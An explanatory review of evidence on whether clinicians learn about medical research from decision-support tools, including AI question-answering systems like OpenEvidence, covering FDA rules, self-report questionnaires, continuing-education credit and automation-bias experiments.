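# Do clinicians learn about research from decision-support tools? Evidence and measurement

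## What the tools show clinicians and what counts as learning

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient or clinical question during care. The clinician may be a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or anyone else licensed to treat patients. The software is usually built into the electronic health record, the system where hospitals and practices keep notes, test results and prescriptions. Researchers have studied such software since the 1970s, and the main argument for it is still that medical research grows faster than anyone can read it. Douthit, Richesson and colleagues argue in *Definitions and Uses*, a chapter of an online textbook on clinical trials, that no clinician can keep up with the literature, or even with the guidelines that medical societies and agencies draw from it.

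Most studies of these tools measure whether clinicians make better decisions while using them. Whether clinicians also learn about the research behind the advice is a separate question. A doctor consults the tool to treat a patient, so whatever she learns from it is incidental learning. That learning matters when the system is down, when she moves to a clinic without it, and when she needs to recognize that the tool is wrong.

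### How research reaches the screen

A "suggestion" is anything a tool puts forward, from a one-line reminder to a page of prose with references. A clinician can learn no more about the underlying research from a suggestion than it contains, and tools differ a good deal in how much they include.

Rule-based reminders contain the least information about research. A programmer turns a guideline into an if-then rule, and the record system displays a message when a patient's data meet the condition. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a reminder to order a haemoglobin A1c test, which measures average blood sugar, for a patient with diabetes. The software uses the diagnosis and the date of the last test. A clinician may see only that the test is due, not the guideline that sets the interval between tests or the trials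 on which the guideline is based.

A reference link, or "infobutton", sits beside an item in the record and opens a page about it. For example, a nurse about to give an unfamiliar drug can click the link next to its name to read the dosing information. Clinicians can learn more from this page than from a reminder, but only if they click the link.

Trial notifications alert clinicians to studies that are recruiting patients like the one they are treating. For example, an oncologist who opens a lung cancer patient's record might see the name of a recruiting trial for that tumour's mutation. OneOncology, a network of US cancer practices with 565 care locations, expects to connect its trial-matching systems to a question-answering tool, according to AJMC's *OneOncology Partners With OpenEvidence to Give Physicians Access Within Clinical Workflows* (2026). A trial that is still recruiting has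 no results to learn, so a notification can give clinicians only awareness, which means knowing that a trial, guideline or finding exists without necessarily knowing what it says. Knowledge is a stricter standard that requires being able to state or apply what the research found without help from the tool.

Language-model systems that answer questions with citations show clinicians far more research. A family doctor might ask, in ordinary words, which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys. The system retrieves passages from journals and guidelines, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The best-known US example is OpenEvidence, which is free to licensed clinicians and makes its money from drug and device advertising. The company told NBC News in May 2026 that about 650,000 US physicians, roughly two-thirds of the profession, use it. It also reported 1.2 million users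 abroad and nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) repeats these figures.

Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, three of them from OpenEvidence, published a more detailed count in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026, covering about 271 million questions from 952,008 US clinicians. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Only 556,200 of the clinicians were physicians, fewer than the company had claimed in May, so it may have been counting more loosely. The number is very large either way, and it will probably grow. In December OpenEvidence offered every US hospital free integration into its record system, which lets the software combine guidelines and trial results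 with the patient's own data, as Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. The company says that six months after launch, over 60% of questions at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, drew on the patient's record, according to Pennic (2026) in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*.

In the JAMA study, clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. Such questions made up 35% of the total in some specialties and as much as 88% in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians have the most to learn from these questions and are least able to spot a bad answer to them. Physicians within ten years of graduation, who are still forming their clinical judgment, used the platform most relative to their share of the workforce.

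Other language-model systems review the clinician's notes in the background, without being asked a question, and display a comment when something looks wrong, as AI Consult does in a group of Kenyan primary-care clinics. A clinician who records a cough and a fever and plans an antibiotic might get a warning that the notes contain no breathing rate. The suggestion then comes as criticism of a plan the clinician has already made.

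### Why a suggestion needs checking

Some suggestions are wrong or out of date. A rule stays the same until somebody edits it, so a reminder can keep recommending a test interval years after the guideline committee has dropped it. Douthit and colleagues list the spread of out-of-date content among the known side effects of decision support.

A citation can also be real and still not support the sentence it is attached to. This seems to be the typical weakness of the newer tools. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven evaluations published between 2024 and 2026, found that the platform avoided inventing references but made errors of interpretation where the references were accurate. A clinician therefore has to read the cited paper, not just confirm that it exists. Eleven studies, some confined to narrow clinical fields, are thin evidence about a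 tool with this many users. The company also keeps updating the system, so a finding from last year may not describe the current version.

Advice can also be wrong for the particular patient. Douthit and colleagues give the example of a reminder to schedule a cervical smear for a male patient. More often, presumably, the advice is right for most adults but wrong for a patient who is pregnant or has one kidney. According to a French-language article, *OpenEvidence* (2026), the editorial that JAMA printed with the usage study said that a reference in an answer does not guarantee that the research has been read correctly or that it applies to the patient.

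Verification means checking a suggestion against its source, another reference or the facts of the patient's case before acting on it. This takes time that clinicians may not have.

### The US rule on reviewing the basis of advice

In the US, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as patient data, studies and guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. The fourth criterion, the one relevant to learning, is that the developer must intend the software to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

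FDA published its current interpretation of that criterion on 29 January 2026, in guidance that replaced a version three weeks old. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the law in other ways. FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for and which patients it covers, list the data it needs, and explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should show the patient information relevant to the recommendation and identify any that is missing. Clinicians should also be able to identify and access the sources, such as a guideline with its date or version.

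Two examples in the guidance show how FDA distinguishes software it regulates as a device from software it doesn't. In the first, software ranks cancer drugs for a patient using a database of clinical studies. It can stay outside device regulation because the developer identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out which ones most closely match the patient. In the second, software ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but the clinician can't get the full reports or see which studies matched, so FDA treats it as a device.

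The agency also excludes urgent decisions. A sepsis alarm, for example, fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. FDA connects this urgency to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or to miss something because no prompt appeared.

The rule gives users the opportunity to check, but a developer could meet the fourth criterion in full even if hardly any users ever opened a source. The rule may also change for language-model systems. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments on it by November. For now, the January guidance is in force.

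### From the screen to unaided use

To learn from a tool in any useful sense, a clinician has to notice a finding the tool shows, check it, believe it for good reason, remember it, and later use it without the tool. A hypothetical guideline change illustrates where this process is most likely to fail.

Suppose doctors have always rechecked patients' potassium three months after starting them on a certain blood-pressure drug. A new trial finds dangerous rises much earlier in people with weak kidneys, and the guideline committee now recommends a test at two weeks for those patients only. A family doctor who hasn't heard about the change prescribes the drug to a patient with weak kidneys.

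A decision-support tool may not show a clinician any research. If nobody has updated the rule, no message appears. If the tool only responds to questions, she may not ask one because she thinks she knows the answer. Or the tool may display only "potassium test due in 14 days", in which case she orders the test and the patient gets the right care, but she sees no mention of a trial or guideline.

Even if the message explains the change, the clinician may not read it. Clinicians ignore or dismiss a large share of alerts, and she may have seen several that morning. If the software has already ticked the test on an order form, she can sign the form without reading the explanation.

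If she does read it, she can open the guideline and see in a minute or two that it applies only to patients with weak kidneys. Her current patient gets the same test whether or not she checks, so skipping the check has no immediate consequence.

Trusting the summary may cause problems later. Suppose the tool's summary left out the condition about kidneys and put every patient on the two-week schedule, and the doctor accepted it because the paragraph was clear and ended with a reference. She would have learned something false. Good prose may make this more likely. In a JMIR news article about physicians' blind ratings of AI answers, the researcher Ghassemi suggested that the most fluent models have an advantage in such ratings. Even a correct belief is poorly justified if she took it entirely on trust, because she would have accepted the wrong version just as readily.

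Retention is the part of a learning gain that remains after a stated delay. A doctor who expects to see the same prompt next time has little reason to remember the content.

The last step is to see what she does without the tool. While covering a shift at another clinic, she starts the drug in a patient with weak kidneys and books the potassium test for two weeks later. That looks like learning, though it could also be habit. If she books the same early test for a patient with healthy kidneys, she has learned to order it without learning the research finding behind it, so a fair assessment needs both kinds of patient.

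Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 70% of the time, given that the previous one did. Then about 12% of displays (0.7⁶) would end in unaided use. But a doctor may see the same suggestion many times. If ten displays were independent, she would have about a 71% chance of learning the finding at least once. They surely aren't independent, since someone who dismissed a message on Monday will tend to dismiss it on Tuesday. Still, these calculations are compatible with a lot of learning or almost none.

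### What counts as a learning effect

Assisted performance is how well a clinician decides while the tool is available. Unaided performance is how well the same clinician decides when it is absent. Learning concerns only unaided performance, and it needs a comparison with similar clinicians who didn't have the tool:

**Learning effect = (change in unaided performance in the tool group) − (change in unaided performance in the comparison group)**

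Suppose a group of doctors gets 60% of test cases right on their own and 80% with a decision-support tool. Researchers then take the tool away and give the doctors new cases of equal difficulty, and they get 60% right again. A comparison group scores 60% both times. The gain in assisted performance is 20 percentage points, but the learning effect is zero.

The comparison group is needed because clinicians also hear about a guideline from colleagues, conferences and journals, and because people get better at tests by taking them. In the invented results below, the tool raises assisted accuracy from 60% to 80% in every case.

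| Invented result | Tool group, unaided | Comparison group, unaided | Learning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better decisions, no learning | 60% → 60% | 60% → 60% | 0 points |
| Everyone learns from other sources | 60% → 70% | 60% → 70% | 0 points |
| The tool teaches | 60% → 72% | 60% → 65% | +7 points |
| Tool users miss what others pick up | 60% → 60% | 60% → 65% | −5 points |
| Tool users lose skill | 60% → 52% | 60% → 60% | −8 points |

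Only the bottom row shows deskilling, a fall in unaided performance after a period of working with a tool. The row above it is easy to overlook because the tool users got no worse, but they didn't learn what their colleagues did. The definition also assumes that the comparison group doesn't use the tool, which is hard to arrange when about 700,000 US clinicians open OpenEvidence in a month.

The best-established results in this field concern assisted performance. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials with more than 1.2 million patients. On-screen tools inside the record system raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from about 39% to about 45% in a typical trial. Results varied widely, with gains of 10 to 62 points in the top quarter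 of trials. These results describe care given while the tool was running, and they are compatible with every row of the table.

Kwan and colleagues also found larger gains where clinicians had to record a reason for declining a recommendation, and where they could carry out the recommended action within the tool. The first feature might well help clinicians learn and the second hinder it, because writing a reason takes some thought about the recommendation, while one-click ordering takes almost none. This is a guess, since the pooled trials measured care, not knowledge.

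### Three predictions

One prediction is that clinicians learn from the tools. A clinician sees a finding when she needs it, associates it with a patient she will remember, and sees it again with the next such patient. Pennic reported that OpenEvidence lets clinicians earn continuing-education credit for questions they ask in practice. Giving credit for this makes sense only if asking teaches them something. If this prediction is right, unaided performance should rise more in the tool group than in the comparison group.

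Another possibility is that the tools don't change what clinicians know. Clinicians may use an answer to treat a patient without learning from it, much as people follow a satnav without learning the streets. They would then perform better only while using the tool, and the learning effect would be near zero. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reports that the platform often reinforced decisions instead of changing them. This loosely fits the possibility of little learning, because a clinician whose plan was already right has less to learn from the answer.

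The remaining prediction is that the tools erode knowledge. Recalling findings and weighing studies are skills that need practice, and clinicians who leave them to software get less of it. According to *OpenEvidence*, the JAMA editorial left open whether ready-made summaries strengthen young doctors' learning or bypass the effort that builds clinical reasoning. If the tools do erode knowledge, the learning effect would be negative, either because tool users got worse or because they fell behind non-users.

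More than one of these predictions could be true. A specialist might learn from the same answer that a trainee merely copies, and a tool could make clinicians aware of more trials while they get worse at judging them. False beliefs also complicate the scoring. If a doctor learns three correct findings and one wrong one from a tool, her total score still rises, and only scoring each finding separately would reveal the error, which she may now use in treating patients.

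## Asking clinicians what they learned

The cheapest way to find out whether clinicians learn from a tool is to ask them in an on-screen question. Clinicians know best whether a finding was new to them. Their answers are good evidence of what they think they learned, but much weaker evidence that the information they took away is correct or that they will remember it next month. Most of these studies also have no comparison group, so they can't measure a learning effect in the strict sense.

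### The Information Assessment Method

The best-known questionnaire is the Information Assessment Method, a short form that a clinician fills in after a search or after reading an emailed bulletin. Pierre Pluye and Roland Grad, family-medicine researchers at McGill University in Montreal, began developing it with colleagues in 2001. More than 15,000 Canadian pharmacists and physicians use it in continuing education, according to the validation study *When Educational Material Is Delivered*.

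The 2008 version has four questions. The clinician gives her reasons for searching, which range from a decision about a specific patient to curiosity. She says whether the search met its aim, what impact the information had on her or her practice, and whether she has used or will use it for a specific patient. Later versions add a question about the expected benefit to the patient.

The impact question separates learning from confirmation, with one box for "I learned something new" and another for "This information confirmed I did (will do) the right thing." Other boxes cover reassurance, recalling something and a change in practice, and four are for complaints, such as disagreeing with the information or thinking it harmful. Clinicians tick all that apply, so a single page can count as both new and confirming. For example, a doctor who has already prescribed the right drug may learn from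 the page which trial supports it.

Bindiganavile Sridhar, Pluye and Grad (2013), in *In pursuit of a valid information assessment method for continuing education*, interviewed 40 family physicians about what they meant when they ticked boxes such as "confirmed" and "learned something new". They compared each explanation with the box's official definition. The explanations matched 88% of the time for "confirmed" and 80% for "learned something new", which was exactly the threshold the researchers had set. About one in five explanations of "learned something new" was therefore missing, unclear or about something else. The interviews show that most physicians understood the words as intended, but not that they knew the research finding.

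The main results come from two groups of clinicians. *Physicians' Assessment of the Value of Clinical Information* (Grad, Pluye and colleagues, 2011) followed 41 Canadian family physicians for 320 days on average as they searched a medical reference library on handheld computers supplied by the study. The same physicians received short summaries of new studies by email on weekdays, analysed separately in *Do Family Physicians Retrieve Synopses of Clinical Research Previously Read* (Grad, Pluye and colleagues, 2011). In the US, *Impact of Knowledge Resources Linked to an Electronic Health Record* (Goodman, Grad and colleagues, 2012) collected ratings from 42 clinicians at the Cleveland Clinic who searched two reference tools, UpToDate and DynaMed, from inside the record system.

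| Study | What clinicians rated | "Learned something new" | "Confirmed I did the right thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad and colleagues, searches | 3,300 pages opened | 38% | 46% |
| Grad and colleagues, emails | 4,548 study summaries | 56% | 31% |
| Goodman and colleagues | 502 searches | 40% | 25% |

The Cleveland percentages look low partly because a quarter of the searches found nothing, and clinicians were not shown the impact question after those searches. Of the 375 searches that found something, clinicians reported learning something new from 54% and confirming their plan with 34%. They also reported that 22% of all rated searches changed a treatment plan.

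In the Canadian group, emails more often taught doctors something new, and searches more often confirmed what they already knew. This makes sense, because a doctor who searches about a patient often has a plan already, while a bulletin about last month's research probably covers something she hasn't read. *E-mailed Evidence Based Summaries Impact Physician Learning More than Practice* (Hannigan, 2009) reports consistent results from an earlier and much larger email study, with 61,493 ratings from 1,007 Canadian physicians. The most common response, at 35%, was "learned something new" with no other box ticked. "Confirmed" on its own accounted for just under 10%.

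Physicians sometimes reported learning from pages they didn't use for a patient. They ticked "learned something new" for 31% of those pages, compared with 44% of the pages they used. But when Grad and colleagues held the other ticks constant, the relationship reversed, and that tick was associated with 30% lower odds of use. A page that only taught physicians something new was therefore less likely to affect a patient's care. This may be because physicians seldom used what they found when they searched out of curiosity. Studies that look only at treatment decisions would miss whatever physicians learned from those searches.

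### Credit for searching

Clinicians often have a practical reason to report that they learned something. US licensing boards and hospitals accept continuing-education credits under a system that the American Medical Association (AMA) runs. The AMA's rules, *The AMA Physician's Recognition Award and credit system* (2017), give half a credit for each online search of a database that an accredited education provider has vetted, however long the search takes. An hour's lecture earns one credit, the same as two searches.

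The same rules deny credit for learning that is "incidental to the regular professional activities" of a physician, such as clinical experience. Looking something up for a patient is very close to that, but it earns credit because an accredited provider certifies the activity in advance and assesses whether the learner achieved its purpose.

The assessment can be minimal. UpToDate logs searches automatically, and the user reflects on what she learned when she redeems the credit. "There are no quizzes", according to *Turn everyday clinical questions into CME*, Wolters Kluwer's page for subscribers, which also covers its AI tool. Users generally have two years to redeem credit, so a doctor may be reflecting on a search she barely remembers.

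In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched a free scheme in which clinicians go back to their own searches, pick out a key learning point and record how it bears on their reasoning, knowledge or future decisions. The software links these reflections to the topics that specialty boards require. Doximity, which offers a rival AI tool, also gives half a credit per eligible activity and lets users claim up to ten credits in one report. Some schemes require more detail. In Washington University School of Medicine's *Point of Care* programme, physicians list the sources they consulted and describe how they applied the information.

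A claimed credit shows only that someone searched an accredited tool and completed the form. A doctor gets the same half credit whether they understood the answer, misread it, or correctly read an answer that was wrong. The written reflections could be more useful to researchers than the credits. Each "key learning point" is a statement about research, so a reviewer could compare a sample of them with the cited papers and count how many are right.

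The Canadian figures are also harder to interpret because the physicians earned credit for filling in the questionnaire. Filling it in may itself teach them something, since it makes them think about what they have just read, which is why educators value the method. But the ratings therefore come only from physicians who paused to reflect, and those who go straight from the page to the next patient may learn less.

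### Self-report in trials and pilots

Random assignment makes groups comparable, but researchers still have to decide what to ask them. Leung, Johnston and colleagues (2003), in *Randomised controlled trial of clinical decision support tools to improve learning*, assigned 169 fourth-year medical students at the University of Hong Kong to a handheld computer with decision-support software, a pocket card with guidelines, or neither. The students then rated themselves on a validated questionnaire with five measures: current use of evidence, expected future use, use around the time of seeing patients, how often evidence was discussed on teaching rounds, and confidence in clinical decisions.

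The handheld group improved on all five measures, the pocket-card group improved less, and the control group hardly changed. The researchers then took the computers away for eight weeks and found no significant decline. The design is unusually good for the field because it includes a comparison group and a period without the tool. But students reported every outcome themselves, and none of the five measures required them to state a research finding. They also knew which device they had. The trial is decent evidence that a convenient tool makes students feel more comfortable with research, and that this lasts at least eight weeks. Their greater confidence is a risk if their knowledge didn't also grow.

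*Impact of Clinicians' Use of Electronic Knowledge Resources* (Maggio, Aakre and colleagues, 2019), a review co-written by David Cook of the Mayo Clinic, classified the Hong Kong results as "attitudes", not knowledge. The reviewers screened more than 10,000 papers and found 25 comparative studies of reference tools such as UpToDate. When a study measured knowledge or skill in a test setting, they accepted only objective scores that participants achieved without access to the tool during the test. For the care of real patients, they also accepted clinicians' own reports, such as "I found an answer", and ten of the 25 studies had only such reports.

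Four studies in the review compared clinicians' knowledge or skill with and without access to a tool. The pooled gain was 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but the 95% confidence interval included zero (−0.13 to 0.95). None of the four studies was randomised, and the estimate fell to 0.10 when only practising and trainee physicians were included. The evidence on clinicians' behaviour was stronger, with a gain of 0.47 and a confidence interval well above zero. The review therefore supports the claim that the tools improve care, but it doesn't establish whether clinicians learn from them.

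Most evaluations of AI tools have not included questions about learning. Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, tested an AI assistant that answers clinical questions with citations. The team included staff of the company that makes it. Twenty-five physicians and four medical students in Portugal used it for five working days, with no comparison group. They gave it 4.27 out of 5 for saving time and 4.16 for improving their decisions that day. Users could give full marks on both questions without remembering anything the next day. The team also did not check whether the answers were accurate.

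The finding that OpenEvidence often reinforced clinicians' decisions is as ambiguous as a "confirmed" tick, because doctors in three different situations would tick that box. The first learns nothing but feels surer of a correct plan, which can still be useful because she may treat the patient sooner or skip an unnecessary referral. The second was following habit and now knows the evidence behind her plan. The third had a wrong plan, and OpenEvidence's answer supported it. This last case is a real possibility, because *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reports that accuracy varied in complex cases, where a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion.

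### Physicians' hopes and fears

Surveys also ask clinicians how they expect AI to affect their learning. Banerjee, Chiew and colleagues (2021) surveyed 210 trainee doctors in London in late 2020 for *The impact of artificial intelligence on clinical education*. Of these trainees, 58% thought AI would improve their training overall. In written comments, they hoped that decision support that included the latest literature would expose them to more recent evidence. Only 46% expected better clinical judgement, and some feared losing skills because software would take over the work that builds them. These were forecasts, since 72% of the trainees did not yet encounter AI regularly in their training.

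In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers collected in the winter of 2023–24 from 357 Swedish physicians who already used AI. Some used ChatGPT without their employer's approval to keep up with research in their field. Some physicians worried that they might forget what they knew, and that younger colleagues would depend on AI and never build up experience. The researchers did not count how many physicians raised each point, so these worries may be common or rare.

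In the DR. INFO pilot, less experienced users tended to rate the decision support more highly, though with 26 people the trend fell just short of statistical significance. These users may have been learning the most, relying on the tool the most, or both, and we can't tell which from opinion surveys.

### How far to trust the answers

Clinicians usually fill in the questionnaire while the answer is still on the screen or just after it has gone. Everything on the page still feels familiar, so it is hard for them to distinguish what they could recall unaided from what they could find again in ten seconds. A faster tool probably makes this harder.

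In the Canadian email study, physicians later came across 21 summaries they had already read by email, and interviewers asked them about each one. In seven cases, the physician did not recognise the summary clearly, or at all. One had read that breastfeeding does not reduce asthma or allergy, but did not remember the email when a patient's question prompted a search on the subject. The seven cases surely exaggerate the forgetting, because people look up what they have forgotten, and they can remember a finding without remembering where they read it. The interviews also took place on average a month after the search. Still, reading a summary clearly doesn't guarantee remembering much of it.

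A clinician can also truthfully tick "I learned something new" after learning only that a trial exists. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Educational Email Alerts for Family Physicians* (Badran, Pluye and Grad, 2015) describes a study in which subscribers to email alerts became more familiar with the recent literature but gained no medical knowledge. A clinician could also tick the box after learning something false. The boxes for disagreement and harm record only the errors that a clinician notices, and in the Canadian search study physicians ticked them for about 20 of 3,300 pages.

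Who chooses to answer can also bias the results. Goodman and colleagues warned that their clinicians were probably more likely to rate successful searches, and they had no count of the unrated ones. They also offered anyone who rated at least 12 searches entry into a draw for an iPad, and the average number rated was 12. The DR. INFO team asked participants at the end whether they would recommend the tool, and only 16 of 29 replied. The resulting score, the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, was 81. If the other 13 had replied, the score would have been 45 if they were all lukewarm and zero if they were all critics. However, the participants who dropped out had rated the tool about as highly in their daily diaries as those who stayed.

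If clinicians are more likely to rate searches they learned from, their ratings can overstate how often they learn. Suppose clinicians learn something from 20% of their searches, and they rate 60% of those searches but only 20% of the rest. They will then report learning in 43% of their ratings, more than double the true share.

A high response rate limits the error that missing answers can cause. In the Canadian search study, physicians rated 83% of their searches. If the unrated searches were similar in length, the share of pages marked "learned something new" would have been between 31% and 48% had every search been rated, whatever the missing answers were. *Courriels Cochrane*, a project that emailed 14 research summaries in French to 899 Canadian physicians, had a much lower response rate. Only 98 physicians replied, sending 474 ratings, less than 4% of the possible total. As in the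 search study, 38% of the ratings reported learning something new, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the other 801 physicians. *Evidence summaries (decision boxes) to prepare clinicians for shared decision-making with patients* had a response rate between these two, with 61% of questionnaires returned, and 52% of those reported learning something new.

Defenders of self-report can argue that no other method works at this scale. Clinicians put hundreds of millions of questions to these tools, and nobody will test them after each one. Ticking a box takes a second, and the software can link the response to a particular page, clinician and date. That is a strong argument for collecting the responses, which are most useful for deciding what to test, but it is only weak support for treating them as a measure of what clinicians learned.

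Some of the weaknesses are easy to fix. The software can request a rating after a random sample of searches, so that satisfied users don't choose which searches to rate. It can record the clinician's plan before showing the answer, so that researchers can see whether the answer confirmed or changed the plan and judge whether the original plan was right. It can also have clinicians write the finding in a sentence instead of ticking a box.

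A tick beside "learned something new" can't show lasting knowledge. To test for that, researchers could wait some weeks, then ask clinicians who ticked the box and similar clinicians who never saw the page one objective question about the finding. Both groups would answer without the tool. If they do equally well, the tick was measuring something closer to satisfaction. If the first group does better, researchers would still want to know whether those clinicians had opened the source or relied on the summary, which the software can record.

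## Recording whether clinicians check suggestions, and how over-reliance affects learning

Besides using questionnaires to ask clinicians what they think they learned, researchers can record what clinicians do with a suggestion, particularly whether they look at the research behind it. McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980), in *Physician response to computer reminders*, did this at a primary-care clinic in Indianapolis. The clinic's computer applied physicians' rules to each patient's record and listed events that might need action. Clinicians acted on 38.4% of these events when they received the reminders and on 19.8% when they didn't.

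Some reminders also cited medical articles supporting their advice. The researchers kept reprints in a small library at the clinic, where anyone could ask for them, and expected doctors whose practice was challenged to be annoyed enough to read the evidence. The citations made no significant difference to care. None of the 31 clinicians (26 interns and residents and five nurse practitioners) borrowed a cited article during the study.

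Even with reminders, the doctors didn't respond to most of the events, and some wrote strong rejoinders on the printed reports, so they weren't simply obeying the computer. For example, the rules called for a yearly potassium test in every patient taking a diuretic that lowers potassium. Some doctors thought that only patients with symptoms or on the heart drug digitalis needed one, and McDonald and his co-authors conceded that this was defensible. These doctors had checked the advice against what they already knew and felt no need to read the opposing argument. We can't tell from one clinic how common that is. But the reminders nearly doubled the response rate even though nobody borrowed the research.

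### How often clinicians open the source

Later systems put the material on the screen. *Effect of CPOE user interface design on user-initiated access* (Rosenbloom, Geissbuhler and Dupont, 2005) reports a randomised trial on seven internal-medicine wards at Vanderbilt University Hospital from April 1999 to March 2000. The researchers added educational material and patient information to the software clinicians used to order tests and drugs. One group saw highlighted links whenever something relevant was available, while the other had to look for the same material in a menu. Clinicians with the links opened something on 3.8% of the days they logged on, compared with 0.6% in the menu group. After adjusting for the number of opportunities, the researchers estimated that the increase was about ninefold (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 18).

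That is a large effect for a small change in design, but use was very low to begin with. A clinician with the links had about 54 chances a day to open the material and did so once every 16 days, or roughly once in 865 chances. Many of those chances were presumably repeats of the same link, so the rate per new topic would be higher.

Language-model tools show their references alongside the answer, so opening one may take a single click, but there seem to be no published figures on how often clinicians do so. The nearest data come from the general public. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above some search results, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits. They clicked on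 an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview, and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% against 16%).

The true rate of source-checking was probably a little above 1%, because the team counted only the next page each person visited and only the first three sources. Doctors may have less time to check than someone looking up a film, but they have better reasons to, because they are responsible for a patient. The rate among clinicians is therefore probably higher than 1%, though there is little reason to assume it is high.

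Miwa, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine*, surveyed 2,850 Japanese doctors in their first two years after medical school. To look up an unfamiliar disease, 41% mainly used textbooks, 2.6% review articles and 1.3% original research articles. Among those who used generative AI as a search engine, 74% said they knew it could make things up, and 71% said they considered whether its output was valid in terms of the clinical evidence. The survey didn't establish how they did this. Many may have asked themselves whether the answer sounded right, which is a real check only if they know the subject.

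### Whether the sources support the answers

A clinician who opens a cited source is now more likely to find a real paper than she was a few years ago. Early versions of ChatGPT often made up references, as *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023) reported. Tools that retrieve documents before answering have largely solved that problem. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence returned for 150 standard prompts. It confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but did not test whether the references supported the claims.

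*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, an automated system that writes medical questions and checks whether the sources in a model's answer support its statements. Its assessments matched the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. Models without web access gave valid web addresses for only 40% to 70% of their sources. GPT-4 with web search didn't invent addresses, but in nearly half of its responses the references failed to support every statement. One unsupported statement was enough to fail a response, so the share of unsupported statements was presumably lower.

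GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the rate for current tools may be much better, though it is unlikely to be zero. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reported in September that even the most advanced models frequently cite the wrong medical papers. Nobody appears to have run a large test of whether the cited sources support the answers clinicians now get every day, even though many clinicians rely on those answers.

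The audit by Lotan and colleagues also suggests the size of the verification burden, the time and effort that checking takes. OpenEvidence returned an average of 33 references per prompt. At one minute each, a doctor would need over half an hour to look at them all, longer than most appointments. In practice she can check one or two and has to guess which ones matter.

### When the advice is wrong

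If a suggestion is right, physicians who check it will usually give the same answer as those who don't. Experimenters therefore plant errors in suggestions and count how many physicians repeat them.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, sent 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-ray cases with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system. Radiologists and other physicians were both much less accurate when the advice was wrong. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of those cases and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

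Gaube and her co-authors call physicians "susceptible" if they gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, but two cases are very few to sort people into types. Radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis about half the time in these cases. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error in each case, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right, which is close to what happened. The experiment is better evidence that most physicians sometimes follow bad advice than that some physicians always do.

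In a 2021 experiment, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, yet it influenced their diagnoses just as much. A survey of their opinions would have suggested that they were wary of AI advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine faculty in a randomised study rated AI advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted it at nearly the same rate whatever its apparent source. This doesn't necessarily mean that attitudes have changed, because the non-radiologists in the 2021 experiment hadn't rated AI advice lower either.

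Physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included such training. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These scores are averages over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they appeared, the loss on those cases was about twice as large.

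The trial doesn't show that the course was useless. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, and the X-ray experiment had no group without advice. Both studies compare bad advice with good advice, so the gap in each combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

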